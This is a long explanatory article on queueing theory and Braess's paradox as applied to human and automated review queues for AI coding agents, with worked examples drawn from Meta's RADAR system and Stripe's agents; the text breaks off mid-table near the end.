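# Can adding reviewers or monitors slow down a multi-agent AI deployment? Braess's paradox and shared oversight queues

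## Review queues and Braess's paradox: the background

Braess's paradox is the finding that adding a road to a network can make every journey slower, even though the number of drivers stays the same and no existing road gets worse. It arises when drivers each choose their own quickest route. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described it in 1968, and researchers have since studied versions of it in electrical circuits, water supply systems and computer networks.

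AI agents (AI systems that take actions on their own) can face similar congestion. A company that runs many agents in parallel will usually want to check some of their actions before they take effect. The check may come from a monitor, an automated classifier that clears or flags each action, or from a review pool, a group of human reviewers whom many agents share. Often the monitor clears what it can and the rest goes to a human, a step known as escalation. If work piles up in front of the reviewers, the natural response is to add reviewers or a second monitor. Whether that can make delays worse, as Braess's added road did, depends on how closely a review system resembles his road network and on how queues behave.

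### Code review at Meta

Meta runs a review system of this kind, which its developers describe in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that monthly code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and attributes more than 80% of that rise to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes pending.

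Meta's response was RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review; a "diff" is Meta's word for a code change). In the terms above, RADAR is a monitor with several stages that sits in front of the human review pool. Many of the changes it handles come from RACER, a Meta coding agent that works from "runbooks", which are preset prompts for one type of job, such as removing dead code or fixing broken tests. RACER writes a change in a sandbox, runs its own checks and submits the result. From there the change goes through these steps:

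1. RADAR checks the runbook's record. Over the past 60 days the runbook must have caused no production incidents, and engineers must have reverted or rejected few of its changes. It must also be under its daily cap, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes.
2. Fixed rules screen out certain code altogether, for instance open-source code.
3. A machine-learned model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. In some parts of the company, a runbook with a good safety record needs a score among the safest 50% of changes, and other AI sources need one among the safest 20%.
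4. A large language model reads the code. It accepts the change only with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and only if every part of the change falls into a category that Meta has listed as safe.

A change goes to human review if it fails at any step. Otherwise, it merges into the codebase after a set delay, during which a human can still reject it.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes by the time of the paper and landed 331,720 of them, with a peak of about 25,000 reviews a day. For changes that RADAR reviewed, the median time spent waiting for review and under review was 35% lower than for changes that humans reviewed. Adams and colleagues also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. RADAR's changes led to fewer reverts and incidents than other changes, but RADAR selects low-risk changes, so the comparison is weak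 evidence of how well it reviews. Adams and colleagues also acknowledge that once RADAR takes the easy changes, the queue for the remaining ones may behave differently.

The comparison with roads depends on who chooses the route. At Meta, the platform routes each change based on its source, the runbook's record and the settings of the organisation that owns the code. RACER can't choose between the monitor and the humans. A RACER mode for bulk maintenance is a partial exception. It assigns reviewers and manages its own queue of changes, so software has some influence over which human gets the work, though Adams and colleagues don't describe it as looking for the fastest reviewer. Human authors have more freedom. When RADAR approves a change that a person wrote, the author can ship it or still wait for a human reviewer. Some human-written changes can go live immediately and get their human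 review afterwards.

The payments company Stripe has a simpler arrangement. According to *Minions*, a post by the engineer Alistair Gray, more than a thousand code changes a week come entirely from the company's unattended agents. An engineer typically starts an agent from a chat message, and may start several at once. The agent writes the change, goes through at most two rounds of the central automated tests, and prepares the change for review. An engineer who likes the result asks another engineer to review it, so here too the agent does not pick the reviewer.

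### Rates, delay and backlog

Queueing theory describes systems like these with a few quantities. The service rate is the number of items a reviewer, pool or monitor can finish per hour when busy. The arrival rate is the number of items that arrive per hour. Utilisation is arriving work divided by the capacity to process it, which for a single reviewer is also the fraction of time they are busy. Delay is the mean time from an item's submission to its final clearance. Throughput is the number of items cleared per hour, and backlog is the number of items submitted but not yet cleared.

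Delay and throughput are easy to confuse because people call both "speed". Myers warns against this in *CS 547 Lecture 2*, a set of university notes on queueing, and explains that over the long run a system can't finish items faster than they arrive or faster than its service rate. So if reviewers are keeping up, throughput equals the arrival rate, and hiring another reviewer changes the delay but not the throughput. If utilisation reaches one, the reviewers stop keeping up and the queue grows without limit.

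With several stages, the arrival rate at each stage depends on what the previous stage passes on. RADAR's recent approval rate was about 60%. If the other 40% all went to human reviewers on a peak day of 25,000 changes, the reviewers would receive 10,000 changes. A small shift in the monitor's threshold can therefore cause a large shift in the human queue.

How long does an item wait? The simplest case is a single reviewer who takes items in order of arrival. Suppose that items arrive at random and independently of one another, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, which means many short reviews and a few long ones. Write μ for the service rate and λ for the arrival rate. Then, as long as λ is smaller than μ,

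delay = 1 / (μ − λ)

A reviewer who can finish 10 items an hour and receives 8 has a utilisation of 80%. The average delay is 1/(10 − 8) hours, or 30 minutes, of which 6 minutes are the review itself and 24 are waiting. The average delay rises to one hour when 9 items arrive per hour, and to two hours at 9.5. Individual delays vary, and at 8 items an hour roughly one item in seven takes more than an hour.

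Items wait 24 minutes even though the reviewer is free a fifth of the time, because arrivals and review times vary randomly. If an item arrived exactly every seven and a half minutes and every review took exactly six, nothing would ever wait. Real arrivals bunch up, and the reviewer can't use the idle time between bunches to get ahead on later items. The less spare capacity there is, the longer each bunch takes to clear. Raising the service rate from 10 to 12 items an hour, with arrivals still at 8, cuts the delay from 30 minutes to 15 but leaves throughput at 8 items an hour.

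Delay and backlog are tied together by a very general rule, Little's law:

backlog = throughput × delay

In the example, 8 items an hour times half an hour gives an average backlog of 4 items, including any that the reviewer is working on. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) describes a student who receives 50 emails a day that need an answer and has 150 unanswered on average. Dividing 150 by 50 shows that she takes three days on average to reply, without timing any emails. By the same reasoning, a review pool with 3,000 items pending that clears 1,000 a day has a delay of three days.

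The law can be derived by calculating, in two ways, the total hours that items spend in the system over a long period. The total equals the average backlog multiplied by the length of the period, and it also equals the number of arrivals multiplied by the mean delay. Setting these equal and dividing by the length of the period gives the law. As Little and Graves stress, the law does not depend on the number of reviewers, the order in which they take items, or how review times vary. It does require a system in a steady state, or a period that begins and ends with an empty queue. The simple formula can mislead when a backlog is growing week after week.

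Little's law also gives a quick derivation of the delay formula. An item that arrives at the single reviewer's queue finds, on average, the average backlog ahead of it. Each item in that backlog needs an average of 1/μ more hours, including the one already under review, because an exponential review time has the same expected remainder however long the review has been going on. The new item then needs an average of 1/μ hours for its own review, so delay = (backlog + 1)/μ. Replacing backlog with λ × delay and solving for delay gives 1/(μ − λ).

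### Four thousand drivers and a free link

In the version of Braess's example that most textbooks now use, 4,000 drivers want to get from Start to End, and they can go through either A or B. Each route has one narrow road and one wide road. A narrow road takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, while a wide road takes 45 minutes however many drivers use it. The route through A is narrow from Start to A and wide from A to End, and the route through B is wide from Start to B and narrow from B to End.

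With only these roads, the drivers split evenly. Each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, so each route takes 65 minutes. No driver would save time by switching routes.

Now someone opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to use it goes from Start to A, over the link to B, and on to End. He uses both narrow roads and neither wide one, so the trip takes 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes. The table shows what happens as others notice and follow, assuming they leave the two old routes in equal numbers.

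| Drivers using the link | Minutes by the link | Minutes by either old route | Average over all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 40 | 65 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,500 | 65 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 80 |

Once 2,500 drivers use the link, their trip is back up to 65 minutes. The other 1,500 now need 77.5 minutes, because the switchers have crowded the narrow roads that everyone uses. So those 1,500 switch too. Each narrow road then carries all 4,000 cars and takes 40 minutes, and every driver spends 80 minutes on a trip that used to take 65.

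Drivers don't go back to their old routes because giving up the link would make their trips longer. A driver who returns to the route through A still needs 40 minutes to reach A, and then he takes the wide road for 45 minutes instead of the narrow one for 40, so his trip takes 85 minutes. The route through B, which starts with the wide road, also takes 85. With 4,000 drivers, a narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, so it is always faster than a wide one, whatever the other drivers do. Even if everyone agreed to stay off the link, each driver would save time by breaking the agreement.

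This is selfish routing, in which each driver or agent takes the route that is fastest for itself and ignores the delay it causes others. The outcome is an equilibrium, a split of traffic in which no one can save time by being the only one to switch routes. The 65-minute split was an equilibrium until the new link gave every driver a way to save time at the others' expense. With the link in place, the 80-minute split is the equilibrium.

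*On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), an English translation of Braess's 1968 paper, uses different numbers, with a flow of 6 vehicles per unit of time. Each trip takes 83 units of time before the new link is added. Afterward, the drivers are spread evenly over three routes at equilibrium, and each trip takes 92. This example shows that an equilibrium needn't put every driver on the new link. It requires only that the routes in use take equal time and that no unused route is quicker. Braess called such a flow "critical" and distinguished it from the optimal flow, which here is still the one in which each trip takes 83 units.

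Nagurney and Nagurney (2020), in *The Braess Paradox*, point out that the paradox never occurs when a central controller routes all the traffic to minimise total travel time. The controller can leave a new link empty if using it wouldn't reduce that total. In the example with 4,000 drivers, sending 500 of them over the link lowers the average travel time slightly, to about 64.7 minutes.

Meta's and Stripe's agents don't choose their routes, so Braess's result seems not to apply to them, but that question needs further analysis.

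Even when the platform chooses the routes instead of the agents, its choices may not be good for the fleet as a whole. If it sends each item wherever that item will clear soonest, ignoring the items behind it, the traffic splits just as it would among selfish drivers. RADAR's rules sort changes by risk, not expected delay, so they match neither Braess's drivers nor the ideal controller.

Braess's paradox doesn't depend on the narrow roads' delay formula of T/100 minutes, which doesn't look much like a reviewer's queue. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Braess paradox* lists the single-server delay, 1/(μ − λ), as one possible measure of delay on a link. It also defines the paradox more broadly, as an increase in delay across the network when one link's capacity rises and demand stays fixed. Under this definition, speeding up a reviewer on an existing route can cause the paradox, just as adding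 a route can. In a single queue with a fixed arrival rate λ, raising the capacity μ always shortens the delay, so the paradox can only come from the way traffic redistributes across several queues.

### From longer delay to less finished work

In Braess's example, adding the link makes the trip longer, but all 4,000 drivers still arrive. Similarly, if a review network suffered from the paradox but still kept up with its arrivals, each item would take longer to clear and, by Little's law, the backlog would be larger, but the number of items cleared per hour wouldn't change. Anyone claiming that added oversight lowers throughput has to explain how the longer delay affects the amount of work.

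Levinson (2026), in *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*, models one such feedback for road traffic. He first recomputed Braess's original network with demand fixed at 6. Adding the link raised the time per trip from 83 to 92 and total travel time from 498 to 552. He then let people travel less as trips took longer. In his default case, the link raised the time per trip from 70.14 to 80.00, and the flow fell from 3.66 to 3.33. He repeated the calculation for 143 combinations of demand settings. The link lengthened trips in 97 of them, and the flow fell in all 97. The flow had to fall in those cases because he assumed that people always make fewer trips when trips take longer. The calculation does show how often the link lengthens trips within that range of settings.

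Unlike drivers who stay home when traffic is bad, agents don't submit less work because reviews are slow. Still, longer delays or lost items would reduce a review system's throughput in three cases.

A deployment may have a fixed fleet, meaning a constant number of agents, each of which starts new work only after its last item clears review. Queueing theorists call this a closed system. In an open system, throughput equals the arrival rate, while in a closed system the number of jobs is given and throughput has to be calculated (Jain 2012, lecture slides). An agent in a fixed fleet that waits longer for clearance submits less often, so longer delays mean less finished work.

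The standard formulas also assume, as Myers does, that a queue always has room for one more item. If a queue has a maximum length, or if requests expire, some items drop out without being reviewed.

The last case is a lower maximum sustainable load, the highest arrival rate a network can handle before one of its queues grows without limit. Nagurney and Nagurney cite a 1998 example by Hai Yang and Michael Bell in which a new road segment reduces the potential capacity of a simple road network. If an added review route did the same, a load the old network could carry might be too much for the new one, and the backlog would grow for as long as that load lasted.

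## One shared queue: when an extra reviewer helps and when a slow one hurts

Agents that share a review pool often share a single queue, where items wait in one line and whichever reviewer is free takes the next. Nobody chooses a route, so selfish routing can't cause delays, and adding a reviewer nearly always cuts the delay. An extra reviewer can still increase the delay if it is much slower than the others, or if the items are parts of one job and some must wait for others.

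### Equally fast reviewers

Suppose that c reviewers share the queue and each can finish μ items an hour. As before, items arrive at random at a rate of λ an hour and review times are exponential. Write a = λ/μ for the arriving work measured in reviewers, so that a = 1.6 means enough work to keep 1.6 people busy. Utilisation is then ρ = a/c. The chance that an item has to wait is given by the Erlang C formula, which van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, set out in a slightly different form:

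P(wait) = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + B), where B = a^c / (c! × (1 − ρ))

mean wait = P(wait) / (cμ − λ)

The terms 1, a, a²/2! and so on are the relative likelihoods of finding no items in the system, one item, two items and so on. B is the total weight of the states in which every reviewer is busy, and an item waits only if it arrives in one of those states. The delay is the mean wait plus the mean review time, 1/μ.

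If two reviewers can each clear 10 items an hour and have separate queues that each receive 8 items an hour, the delay is 30 minutes, as for the single reviewer earlier. If they share one queue with all 16 arrivals, a is 1.6 and B is 6.4, so 6.4/9 or 71% of items wait. The mean wait is 10.7 minutes and the delay is 16.7 minutes. Sharing shortens the delay because, with separate queues, one reviewer can be idle while the other has a line.

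The table shows the effect of adding a third and a fourth reviewer while arrivals stay at 16 an hour. The last column uses a formula from *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026) for the chance of waiting longer than w hours, P(wait) × e^(−(cμ − λ)w).

| Reviewers | Utilisation | Items that wait | Mean wait | Delay | Items that wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
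| 2 | 80% | 71% | 10.7 min | 16.7 min | 37% |
| 3 | 53% | 27% | 1.2 min | 7.2 min | 2.7% |
| 4 | 40% | 9% | 0.2 min | 6.2 min | 0.2% |

The third reviewer saves more than nine minutes per item and the fourth saves less than one.

If all reviewers work at the same speed, adding one can't slow the queue. Suppose each reviewer finishes μ items an hour. When n items are present, c reviewers together finish nμ items an hour if n is at most c, and cμ otherwise. One more reviewer raises that rate when more than c items are present and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This assumes that reviewers don't slow down from fatigue or send items back for rework. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models human experts handling the tasks an AI system escalates, explicitly assumes equal speeds, so its model can't show the slow-reviewer effect.

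Large pools can also run closer to full utilisation. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues explain a square-root rule for staffing. If *a* is the number of reviewers the work would keep constantly busy, the pool should have *a* + β√*a* reviewers, where β sets the quality of service. With β = 1, a workload of 100 requires 110 reviewers, and a workload of 400 requires 420. A little under a quarter of items wait in both cases, but reviewers are busy 95% of the time in the larger pool and 91% in the smaller one.

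*SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on AI agents, applies the Erlang C formula to escalations. In its worked example, an agent's purchase order of €50,000 or more stops until a human decides, and the system refuses the order if no decision comes within 600 seconds. Based on the table, two reviewers would be too few for such a limit and three would be reasonable. *SARC* also argues that when the queue is saturated, an agent that halves its escalations by planning with the rules in mind can help more than extra staff. In this section's example, the two changes help about equally. Halving arrivals to 8 an hour with two reviewers cuts the mean wait to 1.1 minutes, while adding a third reviewer instead cuts it to 1.2.

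Sharing a queue helps less, and can do harm, when items differ greatly in length. In *On Pooling in Queueing Networks*, Mandelbaum and Reiman compared specialised servers that have separate queues with one flexible server that has their combined capacity. For example, if two monitors are each 80% utilised, one running checks that average a minute and the other checks that average an hour, their average delays are 5 minutes and 5 hours. If one monitor twice as fast replaces them and takes everything in order of arrival, the average delay is about 61 minutes for short checks and 91 for long ones. Short checks are 60 times as common, so by Mandelbaum and Reiman's formula the overall average rises from about 10 minutes to 62. They also point out that merging only some of the queues can turn a stable network into one whose queues grow without limit.

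### Checks in series

Many review systems put one check after another, as Meta does with its monitor and its human reviewers. *A Monotonicity Theorem for Tandem Queues* (Tay, 1992) proves that speeding up a check never slows a simple chain of this kind. Each station in the model has one server that handles items in order of arrival, and every item visits the stations in the same sequence. If items arrive from outside, a faster server at any station reduces response time, the delay from entry to exit. If the number of items in the system is fixed, it raises throughput.

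For stations with unlimited waiting room, a short calculation shows why. Let D(n, j) be the time at which item n leaves station j, and S(n, j) the length of its check there. Then

D(n, j) = max( D(n, j−1), D(n−1, j) ) + S(n, j)

Station j can start on item n only once the item has left the previous station and the server has finished the item ahead of it. The right-hand side contains only a maximum and a sum, so shortening a check can bring later departures forward but can't delay any of them. Tay's theorem also covers limited waiting room, where a full station holds up the one before it, and allows an item that is slow to check at one station to be slow at the others too. Adding waiting room has the same benefits as speeding up a server.

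The calculation also applies to a monitor that clears some items and passes the rest to a human, provided that speeding it up doesn't change which items it passes on. Each escalated item then reaches the human no later than before. The theorem doesn't cover a monitor that gets faster by reading less carefully and escalates more items as a result.

*Monotonicity of Throughput in Non-Markovian Networks* (1988) has a similar result for stations with several servers. In a chain that turns items away when the first station is full, adding servers or waiting space raises throughput. Neither theorem covers networks in which agents choose between routes.

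### A slow reviewer

Suppose a reviewer can clear 10 items an hour and receives one an hour. The average delay is 1/(10 − 1) hours, or 6.7 minutes. A second reviewer then joins who clears one item an hour, perhaps because he is new to the code. Each item goes to the fast reviewer if she is free, and otherwise to the slow one if he is free. He keeps any item he starts until it is finished. Capacity has risen by 10%, but the average delay rises to 10.4 minutes.

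The extra time comes from the slow reviewer, who in the steady state gets 7.9% of the items and spends an hour on each. That accounts for 4.7 minutes of the average time per item. The fast reviewer handles the other 92.1% at 6 minutes each, which accounts for another 5.5 minutes, and waiting in the queue adds only a few seconds. Most of the items that went to the slow reviewer would have been better left waiting for the fast one. If she is busy and nothing else is in line, an item that waits for her takes 12 minutes on average, including the review.

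With more arrivals, waiting for the fast reviewer takes longer and the slow one becomes worth having.

| Items arriving per hour | Delay with the fast reviewer alone | Delay with the slow reviewer added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 min | 10.4 min |
| 5 | 12.0 min | 16.3 min |
| 7 | 20.0 min | 20.5 min |
| 8 | 30.0 min | 25.2 min |
| 9.5 | 120 min | 44.7 min |

Adding the slow reviewer starts to help when a little more than 7 items arrive an hour; below that, it hurts. At 9.5 items an hour, the fast reviewer alone has spare capacity for half an item an hour, and the slow reviewer raises that to one and a half. At 10.5, she would fall further behind every hour without him. Whether the hire is a mistake can therefore change from month to month with the workload.

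An even slower reviewer does more harm at low load. If the second reviewer took ten hours per item, the delay at one arrival an hour would be 34 minutes. The slow reviewer gets few items, but each takes a very long time. Kim, Ahn and Righter (2011) note in *Managing Queues with Heterogeneous Servers* that under this rule the mean delay grows without limit as the slow server's speed approaches zero.

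In a fixed fleet, this effect can also reduce how much work gets finished. Suppose two agents each work for an hour on average (with exponential variation) before submitting an item. They complete a total of 1.80 items an hour with the fast reviewer alone, and 1.71 when the slow reviewer is added on the same terms. The drop occurs because the agents sit idle during review, and the average review delay rises from 6.5 minutes to 10.3. A fleet large enough to keep the fast reviewer busy all day would finish more work with the second reviewer.

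### The threshold rule

Rubinovitch (1985), in *The slow server problem*, asked whether a service facility with fast and slow servers should use the slow ones at all. Lin and Kumar had proved in 1984 that the best policy for two servers is to keep the fast one busy whenever there is work and give the slow one an item only when the number waiting reaches a threshold.

The threshold is easy to find if no more items will arrive. If the kth item in line waits for the fast reviewer, whose service rate is μ₁, the expected time until it is finished is (k + 1)/μ₁ hours, because she must first finish the current item and the k − 1 ahead of it. The slow reviewer, whose rate is μ₂, would need 1/μ₂ hours on average. He becomes worth using when the first time is at least as long as the second, so the threshold is μ₁/μ₂ − 1 waiting items, rounded up. For rates of 10 and 1 an hour, the threshold is nine.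 At one arrival an hour, a queue of nine almost never forms, so the slow reviewer sits idle and the delay stays at 6.7 minutes.

The best threshold falls as arrivals increase, because each item that occupies the fast reviewer delays the others behind it. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, the best threshold in the example is three waiting items, which gives a delay of 43.4 minutes. Using the slow reviewer at every opportunity gives 44.7 minutes, only 1.3 minutes more, so the threshold rule matters mostly when load is light. With the best threshold, adding a slow reviewer can't raise the delay, because a high enough threshold amounts to not using that reviewer.

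The no-arrivals formula also gives a rough guide to when the problem matters. If the fast reviewer is at most twice as fast as the slow one, the threshold is one, so the slow reviewer should take an item as soon as one is waiting. Kim and colleagues studied servers who fill idle time with other work that they can't interrupt, such as call-centre staff who make sales calls between incoming ones. Human reviewers with their own work are in a similar position. In that setting, when the two servers have a combined utilisation of 90%, the fast one must be at least eleven times as fast before leaving an item waiting is better than giving it to the slow one.

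With three or more reviewers of different speeds, the best rule is harder to find. Kim and colleagues describe an example by Weber in which the decision to use one server depends on what even slower servers are doing. *Optimality of a Threshold Policy for a Queueing System* (Wang, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy with two thresholds is optimal for one fast server and two identical slow ones. The core ideas of the proof came from the AI model GPT-5.5 Pro. When both slow servers are free, neither takes an item if the queue is below the lower threshold, one does if it is between the two, and both do if it is above the higher one. If one slow server is busy, the other takes an item once the queue is within one item of the higher threshold.

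### Jobs with parts that depend on one another

A large software change may be split among reviewers, who may have to approve an interface before anyone can review the code that uses it. Adding a reviewer can then delay the finish, even if the new reviewer is as fast as the others. Graham (1966) analysed this effect in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* for computers with several identical processors, and credited Richards with pointing it out in 1960. In his model, tasks are listed in a fixed order, and each free processor takes the first unstarted task whose prerequisites are complete.

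Graham's construction for added processors translates into a job with seven checks, listed in this order:

- A, B and C take one minute each.
- D, E and F take one hour each, and can't start until C is finished.
- G takes three hours and can start at any time.

Two reviewers begin with A and B. After a minute, one of them takes C. The other can't start D, E or F yet, so she skips to G and finishes it after 3 hours and 1 minute. Her colleague completes C, then D, E and F in turn. The whole job takes 3 hours and 2 minutes.

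With three reviewers, A, B and C are all done after one minute. D, E and F are now available and come before G on the list, so the reviewers take one each. G, the longest check, doesn't start until 1 hour and 1 minute, and the job takes 4 hours and 1 minute. The third reviewer has added almost an hour because, with only two, one of them happened to reach G early in the list order.

Graham proved that when the number of processors goes from n to n′, the time to finish can grow by a factor of at most 1 + (n − 1)/n′. For a change from two processors to three, the limit is 4/3, and the seven-check job comes close to it. Adding processors can therefore never double the time. The limit also covers shortening tasks or removing some of the dependencies, either of which can also delay the finish.

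The remedy is to reorder the list. Graham notes that with more processors, some list always takes no longer than the old schedule did. In the example, moving G to the top brings the time with three reviewers down to 3 hours. Finding the best list for a large job is harder, and in simulations he reports, schedules were quite often at least 10% longer than the best one. His examples concern the finishing time of a single job, so they don't by themselves show that the average delay would grow for a steady stream of unrelated items.

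### How these effects differ from Braess's paradox

Both effects look like Braess's paradox, since capacity goes up, demand stays the same and the work takes longer. The slow reviewer even seems to fit the broad definition in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, if each reviewer counts as a link. But Braess's paradox comes from selfish routing, including in the version with queues in *Paradoxes and Counter-Intuitive Examples in Analysis of Queues*, a collection of worked examples, whereas in a shared queue a dispatcher or a fixed rule assigns the work.

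Letting agents choose reviewers selfishly would prevent the harm from the slow reviewer. If the fast reviewer took items in order of arrival, an agent choosing for its own item would do better to wait for her as long as fewer than nine items were in line, including its own. At one arrival an hour, agents would almost never use the slow reviewer, and the delay would stay at 6.7 minutes. It rises to 10.4 minutes because the dispatcher never leaves a reviewer idle while an item is waiting.

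At heavier loads, selfish agents avoid the slow reviewer too much. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, they would still use it only once nine items were waiting, although the best threshold is three. The delay would be about 49 minutes instead of 43, still far below the 120 minutes without the slow reviewer. Each agent ignores the time others would save if its item left the line. For servers who fill idle time with other work, Kim and colleagues show that selfish choices become the best ones for everybody if later arrivals have priority, because each item then bears the delay it would otherwise cause those behind it.

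Graham's anomaly doesn't involve a choice of route either, since the processors follow the list mechanically. A platform that assigns every review centrally, as Meta's does, can therefore still have both problems if it uses a bad rule.

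## Two checks and a shortcut between them: the paradox in a review network

Agents have no route to choose when all items wait in one line, but some review policies accept more than one sequence of checks. If agents can pick the sequence, Braess's paradox can occur as it does on roads. *A paradox of congestion in a queuing network* (Cohen and Kelly, 1990) gives an example in which adding capacity to a network of queues raises the mean transit time for everyone. The example isn't about reviewing, but the parts of its network translate easily into a review policy.

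### Two routes to clearance

Suppose that a company clears an agent's action once it has passed one human review and one long automated test. It accepts two sequences:

- Route A goes through human pool A and then a two-hour test.
- Route B goes through a two-hour test and then human pool B.

Each pool can clear 5 items an hour, and 6 items arrive per hour in total. The tests take two hours however many items are being tested, because the company can start another machine for each item, but it can't add people to the pools in the same way.

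The calculation treats each pool as a single reviewer with exponential review times, so a pool's delay is 1/(5 − load) hours, where the load is the number of items reaching it per hour. The formula also holds for items that come from another check, because under these assumptions items leave a queue as randomly spaced as they entered it, and the fixed two-hour test delays them all equally. Agents know the average delay on each route but can't see the current queue lengths.

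The routes take equally long when each carries 3 items an hour. Each pool then takes 1/(5 − 3) hours, or 30 minutes, and the test takes two hours, so the delay on each route is 2.5 hours. No agent can do better by switching, since that would add to the load on the other pool.

### Adding a one-hour monitor

The company then adds a monitor that checks an item in one hour and, like the tests, can handle any number of items at once. An item that has passed pool A may go through the monitor to pool B, and the company waives the long tests if the item passes both the monitor and pool B. The company might reason that two human reviews and a quick machine check are as good as one human review and a long test. Agents can still use either old route, and nothing else changes.

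The first item sent through the shortcut spends 30 minutes in pool A, an hour in the monitor and 30 minutes in pool B, so it clears in two hours instead of two and a half. The table shows what happens as more agents use the shortcut, if the remaining items split evenly between the old routes.

| Items an hour taking the shortcut | Load on each pool | Time by the shortcut | Time by either old route | Average over all items |
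|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 3 | 2 h | 2 h 30 min | 2 h 30 min |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2 h 20 min | 2 h 40 min | 2 h 37 min |
| 2 | 4 | 3 h | 3 h | 3 h |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5 h | 4 h | 4 h 30 min |

Agents keep moving to the shortcut until 2 items an hour take it. At that point all three routes take three hours, and no agent gains by switching. Every item now takes half an hour longer than before the company bought the monitor, including items that don't pass through it.

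The equilibrium also follows from the choices that agents face. An item leaving pool A can take the two-hour test, or the one-hour monitor and then pool B. If agents use both options, the two must take equally long, so pool B must take one hour. Similarly, an item can reach pool B through the two-hour test or through pool A and the monitor, so pool A must take one hour. A pool takes one hour when its load is 4, because 1/(5 − 4) = 1. Two pools with a load of 4 do 8 reviews an hour, but only 6 items arrive each hour, so 2 of those items must get two reviews. The other 4 split evenly between the old routes.

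The monitor slows everyone down because it lets agents replace plentiful machine time with scarce human time. An item on an old route uses one human review and two hours of testing, while an item on the shortcut uses two human reviews and one hour of monitoring. The next table compares the whole system before and after adding the monitor, using Little's law to calculate the average number of items in each place.

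| | Before the monitor | After the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews per hour | 6 | 8 |
| Utilisation of each pool | 60% | 80% |
| Items in the tests or the monitor | 12 | 10 |
| Items in the human pools | 3 | 8 |
| Total backlog | 15 | 18 |

Two fewer machines are busy, and in exchange five more items are sitting with the human pools.

When an agent takes the shortcut, most of the delay it causes falls on other items. When a pool's load is x, one extra item adds x/(5 − x)² hours to the other items' combined time there. At the start, with a load of 3, the first item to cross saves itself 30 minutes and delays the others by 45 minutes in total. With a load of 4, it would delay the others by four hours. So at equilibrium, an item that switched from the shortcut to route A would still take three hours, but it would save the others four hours in total.

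The old split of 3 and 3 is still available after the monitor is added, but Cohen and Kelly describe self-seeking users as unable to refrain from using the new capacity. The calculation assumes that AI agents behave the same way, but whether they do is an empirical question.

A central controller minimizing average delay would send nothing to the one-hour monitor. Even if the monitor took only 30 minutes, the controller would send it about one item every three hours, and the average delay would fall by less than half a minute.

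The calculation measures only delay. After the change, a third of the items get two human reviews and no long test, and the company may consider that a better check than the one it replaced. If so, it could reasonably accept the extra half hour, provided it knows about the delay.

### The general result and its limits

Kameda, in *Models of Paradoxical Coincident Cost Degradation in Noncooperative Networks*, sets out Cohen and Kelly's network with its parameters. Write φ for the service rate of each pool and 2λ for the total arrival rate, so that λ is each pool's load under an even split. The fixed delays are 2 on each old route and 1 on the shortcut. Then, as long as 2λ > φ − 1 > λ,

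delay before = 2 + 1/(φ − λ)

delay after = 3

A pool takes exactly one hour when its load is φ − 1. If φ − 1 > λ, the pools take less than an hour under the old split, so the shortcut attracts agents. If 2λ > φ − 1, the pools would take more than an hour with every item on the shortcut, so some items stay on the old routes. With φ = 5 and λ = 3, both conditions hold, since 6 > 4 > 3. For pools of this size, they hold when total arrivals are between 4 and 8 items an hour.

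The delay before the link is added is always more than two hours, so in this version of the network the link can never raise delay by as much as 50%. In the review example, it raises delay by 20%. Larger pools bring the increase closer to 50%. Suppose the arrival rate and the pools' capacity are both twenty times as large, so that 120 items arrive per hour and each pool can clear 100 per hour. Before the monitor is added, an item spends a minute and a half in its pool, and the total delay is just over two hours. Afterward, the delay is again three hours, an increase of 48%.

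This is the reverse of what happens with a single shared queue, where larger pools are an advantage. In Cohen and Kelly's network, agents keep crossing until each pool takes an hour, and it takes more agents to slow a larger pool to that point. The large pools in this example end up 99% utilised.

Kameda (2002), in *How harmful the paradox can be in the Braess/Cohen-Kelly-Jeffries networks*, studied a wider family of such networks and showed that the added link can never make each user's delay twice as long or more. The review example can come close to that limit. If the monitor took no time, the delay with the large pools would be four hours, nearly twice the delay without a monitor.

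### Faster checks that don't help

A company that sees delays rise after installing a monitor might conclude that the monitor is too slow. But making it faster makes things worse. If the monitor takes t hours, agents are indifferent between the two-hour test and the monitor plus a pool only when the pool takes 2 − t hours. An item on an old route also spends two hours in the test, so

delay = 2 + (2 − t) = 4 − t

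Each minute engineers cut from the monitor's running time adds a minute to every item's delay. The table shows the results for the original pools with 6 arrivals an hour.

| Time in the monitor | Items an hour taking the shortcut | Load on each pool | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes or more | 0 | 3 | 2 h 30 min |
| 75 minutes | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2 h 45 min |
| 60 minutes | 2 | 4 | 3 h |
| 30 minutes | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3 h 30 min |
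| 0 minutes | 3 | 4.5 | 4 h |

A monitor that takes 90 minutes or more does no harm because no agent has a reason to use it. An engineer who timed only the monitor would see each upgrade as a success, since items would pass through it faster and more agents would choose it.

The company could hire reviewers instead. The pools are the obvious bottleneck because they are the only part of the network where items wait. But Altman, Kamble and Kameda warn in *A Braess Type Paradox in Power Control Over Interference Channels* that when users act selfishly, adding capacity to a bottleneck link may increase the delays of all users. In the review example, hiring doesn't increase the delay, but it doesn't reduce it either until the pools' service rate has risen considerably. The next table varies both pools' service rate and keeps the monitor at one hour.

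| Items each pool can clear per hour | Delay without the monitor | Delay with the monitor | Items an hour taking the shortcut |
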